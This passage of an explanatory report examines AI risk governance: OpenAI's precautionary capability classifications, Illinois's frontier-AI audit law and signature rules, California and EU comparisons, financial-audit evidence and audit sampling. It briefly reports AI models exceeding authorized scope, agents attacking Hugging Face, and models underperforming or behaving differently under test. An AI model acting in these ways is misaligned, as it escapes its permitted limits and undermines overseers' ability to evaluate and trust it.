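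Journalists have trouble with the wording too. After the ChatGPT agent release, Semafor presented the precaution as a warning in its headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). The day after OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, Park's *OpenAI Pauses Astra at 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company's tests had found the model had crossed into that level. Park turned out to be right about Astra, but the evidence came more than three weeks after the article.

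Precaution can also become a habit. Once the safeguards are on, a developer has less reason to pay for a trial that would show whether they are needed, and nobody can disprove a statement like "we cannot rule it out". The safeguards also burden both legitimate users and OpenAI. OpenAI admitted that its limits would stop some defenders from fixing vulnerabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, at a time when OpenAI still said only that Astra might be Critical.

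None of this is a good reason to wait for proof before adding safeguards. The objections are mostly to what OpenAI leaves out, and it could answer them by giving a rough probability with each precautionary classification and saying what result would end the classification. It has partly done this for biology, where it says laboratory studies could change its view, but it hasn't said what those studies would have to find.

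### GPT-6.1 Astra and the rules since September

OpenAI's next major decision wasn't based on a capability threshold. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

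The framework includes alignment among the safeguards a Critical model may rely on, but its High and Critical levels measure capability. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was that it acted without permission, so a report that gave only its capability ratings would have left out the reason for the decision.

The November post also describes a stricter process in which models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to employee use, and again before public release. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. However, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a configuration error gave a model in training limited access on 20 September, and that OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

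The post says OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the framework, the group reviews every covered release. The post's looser wording may only mean that the group doesn't see each early training decision. If it also applies to releases, it weakens the procedure.

A separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, explains how OpenAI's practices fit laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

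According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all AI developers prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. The levels would be defined partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

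## The Illinois law that requires a lead auditor's signature

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to publish a signed conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. From 2028, an Illinois law will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, and the lead auditor will have to sign the results. The signature will cover whether the company followed the law and its own published rules, not whether its models lack dangerous capabilities.

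Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) into law on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

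### What the auditor checks

The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and makes sure its staff do all this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already contain much of this.

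Companies choose their own thresholds, but the Act defines the danger they must manage. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts much higher, so a company that planned only for harm on that scale could miss risks the Act covers.

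Each new model also needs a transparency report that summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. The Act encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but doesn't require them. A company could therefore leave out the number of runs, the elicitation methods and the confidence intervals, and do badly on STREAM, without breaking the law.

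### Competence, independence and access

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could probably meet this requirement by hiring AI researchers as consultants. The Act doesn't require the lead auditor to have that expertise personally, so the person who signs may depend on colleagues to judge whether a biological test was any good.

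Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the results. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch to another the next year. The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or specifically prevent auditors from reviewing their own earlier work. For example, Deloitte graded Anthropic's 2025 planning trial. If Anthropic hired Deloitte to audit its framework, the auditors might have to assess a test that their colleagues had helped to run.

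Free resources raise a similar question. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item reposted on a California state senator's website, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor that uses free credits only for the audit probably has no financial interest in the developer. This would be less clear if the auditor could keep credits for its own research, as METR does with some of the tokens that developers give it.

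The auditor gets access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run the model. The company may insist on confidentiality, require the auditor to work on its premises, and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents.

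Under these restrictions, an AI auditor who had to leave all the notes behind might be unable to show later that the evidence supported the conclusion. Financial auditors normally have to keep enough documentation for an experienced colleague to understand what they did and why. The Act requires the company to keep an unredacted copy of the report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, but it has no retention rule for the auditor's working papers.

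### What the signature certifies

The audit report must include:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the Act
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to carry them out
- a list of the people involved in the audit
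- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit"

The word "results" most naturally refers to the findings on compliance, deviations and internal controls. Law firms describe the audit's scope differently. Latham & Watkins says it covers the Act's requirements, while Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to the Act's framework requirements. The Act limits the audit to "this Section", meaning Section 10, which contains the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, audits, redactions and false statements. The main rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections.

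| Question | Does the audit have to answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the company publish a framework and follow it? | Yes |
| Do the senior staff responsible have enough authority? | Yes, as part of the assessment of internal controls |
| Did the company make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk? | Yes, but statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt |
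| Did the company report safety incidents to the state on time? | Not directly |
| Did the company test its models enough? | Only if its framework sets a standard that the auditor can check |
| Is each model below the company's danger thresholds? | No |

The rule on false statements brings the auditor closest to the evidence about a model. Suppose a company announces that its model can't help novices make a pathogen, although its staff have an unpublished trial showing that it can. An auditor who found the trial would have good reason to report a violation. But if the company honestly relied on a small trial that missed a real effect, its statement could be wrong and still comply with the Act.

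The assessment of senior staff should help readers see who makes the decisions. At Anthropic, an auditor would presumably check whether the Responsible Scaling Officer can stop a release in practice. At OpenAI, the auditor might examine how often Sam Altman has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. But the Act doesn't require the report to name these people, and nobody at the company has to sign anything. Companies must give the state three points of contact, but the main contact's job under the Act is to receive inquiries.

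The audit also takes place once a year, and developers may release several models in that time. The lead auditor will usually be reviewing decisions the company has already acted on, so the signature isn't an approval of any release.

### No required sample size

The Illinois General Assembly did not specify any tests that developers must run, a minimum number of attempts or a level of confidence for the conclusions. The auditor compares what a company did with what it promised, so how strict the audit is depends heavily on how specific the promises were.

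Suppose a framework commits a company to 59 attempts at a simulated network attack before the company rules out that capability. If the company makes ten, the auditor can report a deviation. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", the company may well comply with ten attempts, even though ten failures are weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. The signed audit would then be as favourable as if the company had made 300 attempts.

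The Act penalises a developer that breaks its own rules, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. An auditor under the Act could easily have found the missed deadline that Anthropic disclosed in its 2024 self-review, because the policy gave a date. Anthropic has since replaced some of its fixed tests with judgements, which may be more sensible but are harder for an outsider to check.

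The Act limits how vague a framework can be. The framework must cover ten subjects, and a company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so readers can at least see when the company drops a specific promise.

The sample size problem also applies to the audit. Suppose a company runs 40 evaluations in a year and skips a required step in four of them. An auditor who checks ten at random has about a 30% chance of finding none of the four. Checking 20 reduces the chance to about 5%. In either case, an auditor who found none could sign a report that describes no deviations. Because the report must describe the audit's methodology, it ought to include how many evaluations the auditor checked, but the Act doesn't explicitly require that number.

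The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the established rules for auditing financial statements. They cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and supervise staff, but not how many attempts are enough to conclude that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, or how to tell whether it is deliberately underperforming.

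A financial auditor's opinion states a level of confidence, "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute. An Illinois auditor could use the same term, but the Act doesn't require it or any other grade of confidence, such as those in the proposed AI Assurance Levels. "Substantially complied" describes how well the company behaved and doesn't indicate how sure the auditor is.

### Are there any qualified auditors?

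Industry groups objected to the audit requirement from the start. TechNet, an association of technology executives, argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that Senate Republican leader John Curran said at a committee hearing in May that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor.

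Legislators then clarified who could conduct an audit and what it had to cover, drawing on recommendations from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports regulation. They also delayed the main requirements from 2027 to 2028. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told the remaining critics that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the audits.

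Latham & Watkins expects few candidates for lead auditor at first, because accountants may lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Firms have until 2028 and can solve much of that problem by working together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers hold a trial audit first.

The lack of standards is harder to fix. Two competent firms could examine the same company and reach different conclusions because only one of them judged a missing test to be material. But auditors need no new science to check whether a company finished its tests before release or gave its board the report it promised. An audit limited to such questions would still be useful, as long as readers didn't mistake it for an assessment of the models.

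Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, objected instead that small companies with few or no lawyers would struggle to pay for audits. This is a weak criticism of the audit requirement, which applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. He also argued that more companies would reach that level as the industry grew. That is likely, but a company with that much revenue can afford an auditor.

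### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. It can redact information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. An auditor's name would rarely meet these grounds for redaction, so the published copy should normally show who signed.

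If the Attorney General or the agency asks for more access, the Act again provides only for a redacted report. If a company redacted as much as Anthropic did from METR's assessment of its AI research, neither the public nor the state could easily judge whether the evidence supported the auditor's conclusion.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done, publish a required document or follow the company's own framework. For the smallest company the audit requirement covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Most developers are likely to worry more about bad publicity than about these penalties.

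These penalties apply only to developers. The Act sets none for an auditor who does careless work or signs a false report, and it gives members of the public no right to sue for a violation. An auditor could still face a claim under other laws, such as fraud laws. The signature mainly puts the lead auditor's reputation at risk. The evidence on whether that makes auditors more careful comes from financial audits rather than AI audits.

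### Who signs under other American laws

The signature clause closely resembles one in California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he objected to the bill because it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately accounting for whether the model was used in high-risk settings.

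SB 1047 would have required the lead auditor to sign and certify the results of a yearly audit, as in Illinois. It would also have required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement to the Attorney General. In it, the officer would have assessed how much harm the model could cause and whether the company's precautions might be insufficient, and described the testing and other evidence behind the statement. No state law since then has tied a responsible executive so directly to both the conclusion and the evidence for it.

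| Measure | Outside audit | Who signs or answers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Every year | The lead auditor and a senior executive would each have signed |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Not required | The company answers to the Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025, amended 2026) | Not required | The company answers to the Attorney General |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Every year from 2028 | The lead auditor signs, and the company answers to the Attorney General |
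| AB 1405, California (2026) | Not required, but the law regulates auditors | The auditor, which may be a firm, signs |
| SB 813, California (2026) | Voluntary | State-designated organisations report on their own methods and funding |
| White House accord (2026) | Promised by six companies | Nobody is legally answerable |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, much as the Illinois law does. Both laws leave it to the company to describe how it uses outside evaluators. A signature matters less under these laws because there is no outside evaluator's conclusion to sign.

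California's two 2026 laws fill some of the gaps in the Illinois Act, but neither requires any developer to have an audit. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only auditors registered with the state may check compliance with California's AI laws. They can't assess their own work, and people who recently worked for a company in a relevant job can't be assigned to its audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

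AB 1405 also requires the report to describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. This may be more useful to readers than a signature. If a company refused to let the auditor see its raw test transcripts, the report would have to disclose that. Under the Illinois law, readers might have to infer it from the description of the information reviewed.

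California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to sign and date a statement that the audit followed the law's requirements. An earlier version, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarised it, required a signature from "each auditor". The final law requires one from the "AI auditor", which it defines as a person, partnership or corporation. A firm could therefore sign in its own name, and readers might not learn who led the work. But the state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, a more direct sanction than any in the Illinois Act.

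Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. The Illinois Act lets a developer stop its auditor from keeping documents, but a developer that wanted one audit to cover both states would have to allow it.

SB 813 addresses the lack of standards by providing for working groups to help identify them, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The state will also designate independent verification organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. An earlier version defined an "advanced safety standard" for models that substantially exceeded the minimum requirements, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The digest of the final law does not mention this standard.

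An audit may help a company that is sued over harm caused by a model. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An earlier draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final wording is safer because a court can consider how good the audit was. Newsom has since brought some deadlines forward to 2027, so standards developed in California could be ready before the first Illinois audits.

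The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both California laws because national and international standards were still developing. Waiting would reduce the risk of conflicting rules, but standards for a new kind of audit are likely to develop faster once auditors start doing it.

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force and is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* explains that developers can comply with a federal standard instead of the Act only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

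### The European code on how much testing is enough

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers the testing itself in more detail. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models, and each signatory must send a model report to the European AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

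The report must justify the conclusion that a model's risks are acceptable, state the safety margins, and describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. This last requirement resembles STREAM's criterion on falsification. The company must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they can show that a test went badly wrong. Five random examples would include at least one spoiled run 97% of the time if a software fault spoiled half the runs, and about two-thirds of the time if it spoiled a fifth of them.

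The Code also requires evaluation teams to combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the particular danger. It suggests qualifications such as a relevant PhD, recognised publications or three years of applied experience. These qualifications concern the people who run the tests, while the Illinois Act applies its competence requirement to the auditing firm.

Teams must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the evaluations. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an indication of adequate time for most risks and methods. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had 15 between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final findings. Neither period necessarily breaches the Code, since the figure is only indicative and the companies' own teams may have had longer. The 20-day figure is still one of the few official figures that readers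 can compare a testing period with.

The Code requires rigorous tests and elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do, but it sets no minimum number of attempts. Leaving out a minimum is reasonable for rules that cover everything from multiple-choice questions to laboratory trials, but it leaves the AI Office to judge whether ten attempts were enough.

Signatories must normally use independent outside evaluators as well as their own teams. They can skip the outside evaluators if the model is similar to another that has already been shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Illinois Act has no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor, so companies have a stronger reason to help create a supply of auditors.

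Under the Code, a board committee or another suitable independent body oversees the risks, senior executives manage them, and another executive monitors how well this is working. That executive can't also be in charge of the core business activities that create the risk, such as research and development. Anthropic would probably need to give this role to somebody other than Jared Kaplan, who was also its chief science officer.

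No individual has to sign the model report. The company is accountable for it to the AI Office, which receives a much fuller version than the public does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties under the AI Act.

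## What happened when company auditors had to sign by name

No AI law has yet produced data on whether signing by name makes auditors more careful, and the Illinois signature rule won't apply until 2028. The closest evidence comes from financial auditing. By early 2016, 16 of the 20 countries with the largest stock markets made auditing firms disclose which partner had led each audit, according to the *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Audits seem to have improved in Britain after such a rule, but a study with better comparison groups found little effect from the American rule.

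### The British signature rule

British law has required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits from before the rule with those from its first year. It also compared British companies with matched companies in the United States and with others elsewhere in Europe.

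Researchers can't observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the company's accounts. One sign is "abnormal accruals". Accruals are the adjustments that make a company's profit differ from its cash flow, such as recording a sale before the customer pays or spreading a cost over several years. Researchers estimate how large accruals would normally be for a company of that kind. If the actual figure is far from the estimate, managers may have manipulated the profit and the auditor may have let them.

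Abnormal accruals fell in the first year of the British rule. Relative to a comparison group, they fell by 4.1% of a company's assets, a large effect given that the average level in a later American sample was about 10% of assets. Meeting an earnings threshold, another possible sign of manipulation, also became less likely. Auditors more often issued qualified reports, in which they state a reservation about the accounts, and profits became more informative to investors.

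Average audit fees rose from $475,900 to $477,000. The raw difference was only about 0.2%, but it was statistically significant after Carcello and Li controlled for client and auditor characteristics.

These results are hard to interpret because Britain introduced the rule during the financial crisis, at about the same time as other audit and reporting requirements. Comparing British companies with foreign ones helps only if the crisis affected both in the same way. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) used French, German and Dutch companies whose auditors had been signing by name for at least two years. Relative to those companies, British companies attracted more analysts, and the analysts' profit forecasts became more accurate. But Blay and colleagues found no significant change in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced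 its own rule. The SEC notes their suggestion that Dutch auditors may already have been accountable enough.

### The American rule and its comparison groups

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, raised the idea of a personal signature in 2009. Investor groups supported it and the large accounting firms objected. Since 31 January 2017, the board has instead required firms to name the partner on a separate form, filed on its website within 35 days of the audit report first appearing in an SEC filing. The report still carries the firm's signature, not the partner's.

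Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the first five months of the rule. Li had also co-written the British study. The team first compared up to 3,226 companies with the same companies a year earlier. On that comparison alone, the rule seemed to raise audit fees and improve some measures of quality.

Those changes might have happened anyway, so the researchers also used two comparison groups. The first consisted of large companies that had already identified their audit partner in published material from shareholder meetings. The second had audit reports dated in the seven months before the rule took effect. The estimated effect is the change among companies newly subject to the rule minus the change in the comparison group:

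(*T*₁ − *T*₀) − (*C*₁ − *C*₀)

Here *T* is the average for the companies newly subject to the rule, *C* is the average for the comparison group, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after. The researchers also adjusted for differences between companies, such as size and debt.

| Measure | Before and after only | Compared with companies that had already named the partner | Compared with companies audited just before the rule |
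|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals, as a share of assets | **−0.5 points** | −0.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Score for the risk of a misstatement (average about 1.2) | **−0.045** | +0.009 | +0.017 |
| Probably incorrect opinions on financial controls | **+1.5 points** | +1.7 points | −1.9 points |
| Audit fees | **about +4%** | **between +4% and +5%** | about −1% |

Bold figures are statistically significant at the 10% level or better. All three quality measures changed significantly in the simple comparison, one of them for the worse, but none changed significantly relative to either comparison group. Fees rose relative to one group but not the other. A third comparison, with British companies, also found no significant effect.

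Using the first comparison group, the confidence interval for the change in abnormal accruals runs from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%. This range includes a modest improvement but excludes one as large as the 4.1% found in Britain.

Cunningham and colleagues tried nine measures of quality, and one improved relative to both main comparison groups: companies began to recognise bad news in their profits sooner. Accruals also improved at companies with weak financial controls or a high risk of lawsuits. The researchers ran nearly 80 tests on subgroups like these, and nine gave significant results at the 10% level, about as many as chance would produce. The result for companies with weak controls was stronger than that and is worth testing again, but it isn't enough to show that naming partners improves audits in general.

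*Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same first year, finding better audits, higher fees and shorter delays. According to Cunningham and colleagues, an earlier version of that paper relied on comparisons over time without a separate comparison group of companies. The disagreement is therefore largely about what would have happened without the rule, and the study with comparison groups gives better evidence on that question.

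### Why Britain and America may differ

The American rule is weaker because the partner is named on a separate form and appears later in a database, whereas a British partner signs the report that investors read. Accounting firms had argued that naming the partner in the audit report could expose that person to extra liability under securities law. The separate form was designed to avoid this, but it may also have removed much of the partner's incentive to be careful.

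American partners may also have had less room to improve. They already faced the oversight board's inspections and the threat of private lawsuits, whereas Britain doesn't allow American-style class actions. If so, a signature helps most where few other people check the auditor's work, which would be encouraging for AI audits.

The crisis may also have produced much of the British effect. We can't tell from the studies which explanation is right, and the American study covers only the first year, which is too short a time to build a reputation. Errors also take time to emerge. Among the companies in the American study, a restatement came on average 786 days after the start of the period it corrected, so the researchers had to rely on indirect signs of a bad audit instead of waiting for proof.

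### How a name could help, and how it could do harm

Naming the partner who led an audit lets people connect it with that partner's other audits. The SEC cites research from Taiwan, where partners' names are public. That research found that after one client corrects its accounts, the same partner's other clients are more likely to have errors in theirs. Investors or audit committees could use that record when choosing a partner, but in the United States they seem to have made little use of it at first. Doxey and colleagues, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found no significant trading around the disclosures, even when a company had changed partner.

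AI auditors would gain or lose a reputation more slowly than company auditors. A lead auditor might sign only one or two AI audits a year, and a missed capability could go unnoticed for a long time because nobody tried to use it.

Legal liability is a more direct incentive, because a partner who could lose money over a careless conclusion has a reason to order another test or refuse to sign. But it can also lead partners to do extra work that protects them without improving the audit. In a theoretical model by Carcello and Santore, named partners collect more evidence and report more cautiously than their firms would like. The SEC points out that the model leaves out investors, who might benefit from that caution.

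A third possibility is that signing makes people stop and think. The oversight board argued in 2009 that signing has psychological effects. The best-known experiments on signatures seemed to support a related idea. In *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports* (2012), Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. In one of their studies, thousands of customers reported their mileage to a car insurer.

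In 2020, all five authors and two other researchers published an attempt to repeat the work. They found no benefit from signing first in five related experiments or in a direct replication with 1,235 people. In 2021, the researchers who run the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. The paper was about where people sign, so its retraction doesn't show that signing has no effect. But it removes what had looked like good evidence that a small change to a form could make people more honest.

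Signing by name may also make AI evaluators too cautious to be useful. If evaluators expect personal blame for a missed danger but none for a false alarm, the safest conclusion for them is "we cannot rule it out", whatever the model. Some accounting firms warned that partners would avoid risky clients, and AI evaluators might similarly avoid the most dangerous models.

Deng, Kim and Ye (2019), in *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, use a theoretical model to argue that naming audit partners can distort which partner gets which client, because each audit then affects the partner's career. They suggest this could help explain the mixed findings.

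Blaming a signatory who lacked control over the work is unfair. A company audit partner can ask for more evidence, direct the team and refuse to sign. But an AI auditor who signs without being able to see the raw transcripts or run the released model would be answering for the developer's choices. A firm could also have a junior employee sign to protect its senior staff. Anyone who signs therefore needs the power to delay the report and to state publicly what evidence was missing.

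### A laboratory report

Testing laboratories, by contrast, use a name on a report to show that a qualified person checked it, whether or not signing made that person more careful. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a report to identify the person who authorised it. The 2005 edition called for that person's name, position and signature or an equivalent, while the 2017 edition requires only identification. The laboratory must also record which staff it has judged competent to authorise results.

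The same report also includes what a reader needs to judge the conclusion. Suppose a town asks a laboratory whether the average arsenic level in its tap water is below a limit of 10 micrograms per litre. The second column shows what the laboratory's report might contain, and the third shows the equivalent for the invented AI company's 200-question test in the first section.

| Part of the report | Water test | AI test |
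|---|---|---|
| Sampling plan | 20 taps, drawn at random from a list of all 3,000 | 200 questions, and how the testers chose them |
| Item tested | Numbered bottles, with their condition and dates | The exact model version and its safeguards |
| Method | The procedure and any departures from it | The prompts, tools and computing budget, and any departures |
| Result and uncertainty | 9.2 ± 1.0 micrograms per litre | 52% ± 7 points |
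| Rule for a pass | The result plus its uncertainty must be below 10 | The score plus its uncertainty must be below 60% |
| Authorisation | An identified member of the laboratory's staff | An identified member of the testing organisation |

The standard defines a "decision rule" as a rule for how uncertainty affects the verdict. Unless the specification already includes one, the laboratory must agree it with the customer in advance and state it in the report. In the example, the water fails because 9.2 plus the uncertainty of 1.0 is 10.2, which is over the limit of 10. A looser rule that ignored the uncertainty would let it pass, with roughly a 5% chance that the true average was over the limit. That rule would also pass a result just under 10, with a chance of error close to 50%.

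This carries over well to AI. The invented company's score passes if its questions are independent but fails if they come in related families. A company that had published its decision rule beforehand couldn't choose between those two calculations after seeing the score.

When someone else collects the samples, as when the town fills the bottles itself, the standard also requires the laboratory to state that its results apply to the samples as received. The laboratory can't vouch that they came from the right taps. Outside AI evaluators are usually in the same position because the developer supplies the model. They could include the same kind of statement unless they have confirmed that the public will get the version they tested.

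Laboratories also have to check that their methods keep working, for example by testing a reference material with a known amount of arsenic. The reference material resembles the positive control described earlier, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Unlike arsenic, though, a model might behave differently if it recognises a test.

### How financial auditors choose a sample

A company may have thousands of invoices, so its auditor checks some of them and draws a conclusion about the rest. Under ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, every item must have a chance of selection, and the sample must be large enough to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The standard doesn't set a fixed sample size, and it lets auditors use either statistical methods or their own judgement.

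Suppose a company's books show that customers owe it $40 million, and the auditor can tolerate an error of up to $2 million, or 5%. One common method treats every dollar as an item. The auditor starts at a random point, picks every 667,000th dollar to get a sample of 60, and checks the invoice each one belongs to. Larger invoices are more likely to be included, and any invoice above $667,000 is certain to be. If all the selected invoices are correct, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the total overstatement is below 5%.

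This is almost the same calculation as the earlier one for 59 failed attempts at a network attack, because the statistics don't depend on whether the items are invoices or model runs.

Two of the standard's rules for handling errors would also be useful in AI testing:

- If the auditor can't check a selected item and has no suitable alternative, it counts as an error. An AI tester could likewise count a run with a missing transcript as a possible success for the attacker.
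- The auditor can dismiss an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work has made it highly certain that the error doesn't represent the rest of the population. A tester who sees one successful attack in 50 attempts should need equally strong grounds to call it a fluke.

Otherwise, the auditor has to work out what each error implies for the items nobody checked. If a selected $10,000 invoice should have been for $8,000, it is overstated by 20%. The auditor applies that 20% to the whole $667,000 interval the invoice represents and estimates an error of about $133,000.

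### The missing population

An auditor can make that projection because the company has a list of its invoices. The list might be incomplete, and auditors have separate tests for that, but everyone agrees on what it should contain. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways a person might use an AI model to make a weapon or attack a network. New tools and prompts keep creating more ways, and a determined attacker will look for ways the testers didn't cover.

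Auditors sometimes also choose items deliberately, such as the largest or most suspicious invoices. International standards allow this, but auditors can't project the results onto the items they didn't select. Most dangerous-capability tests are closer to this kind of selection, because experts write the questions that seem most relevant. That is a sensible way to look for danger, but a 52% score on those questions isn't an estimate of how the model would do on every task that matters to an attacker, however small the margin of error.

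Some parts of an AI audit have a population that can be sampled. An auditor could draw evaluations at random from a developer's full list for the year, or transcripts from all the runs of one test, and check whether staff followed the stated method. For these parts, the auditor could copy financial practice almost directly, provided the developer hands over the complete list rather than its own selection.

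Testers of capabilities could define a narrower population of tasks to sample from. They would publish a description of the threats they cover, divide each threat into the skills it requires, and draw tasks at random for each skill. The confidence interval would then apply to that population. Experts would still have to judge how much of the real danger the population left out, and the person authorising the report could fairly answer for that judgement only if the report stated it separately from the interval.

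## A proposed scale of confidence for audits of AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which auditors would state in their reports next to their conclusions. The level would help readers distinguish a finding of low risk based on three weeks of testing a model from the same finding based on two years inside the company.

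Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to work on policy at OpenAI. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported that in January 2026 he launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by then, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

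### The four levels

| | Limited (AAL-1) | Moderate (AAL-2) | High (AAL-3) | Very high (AAL-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
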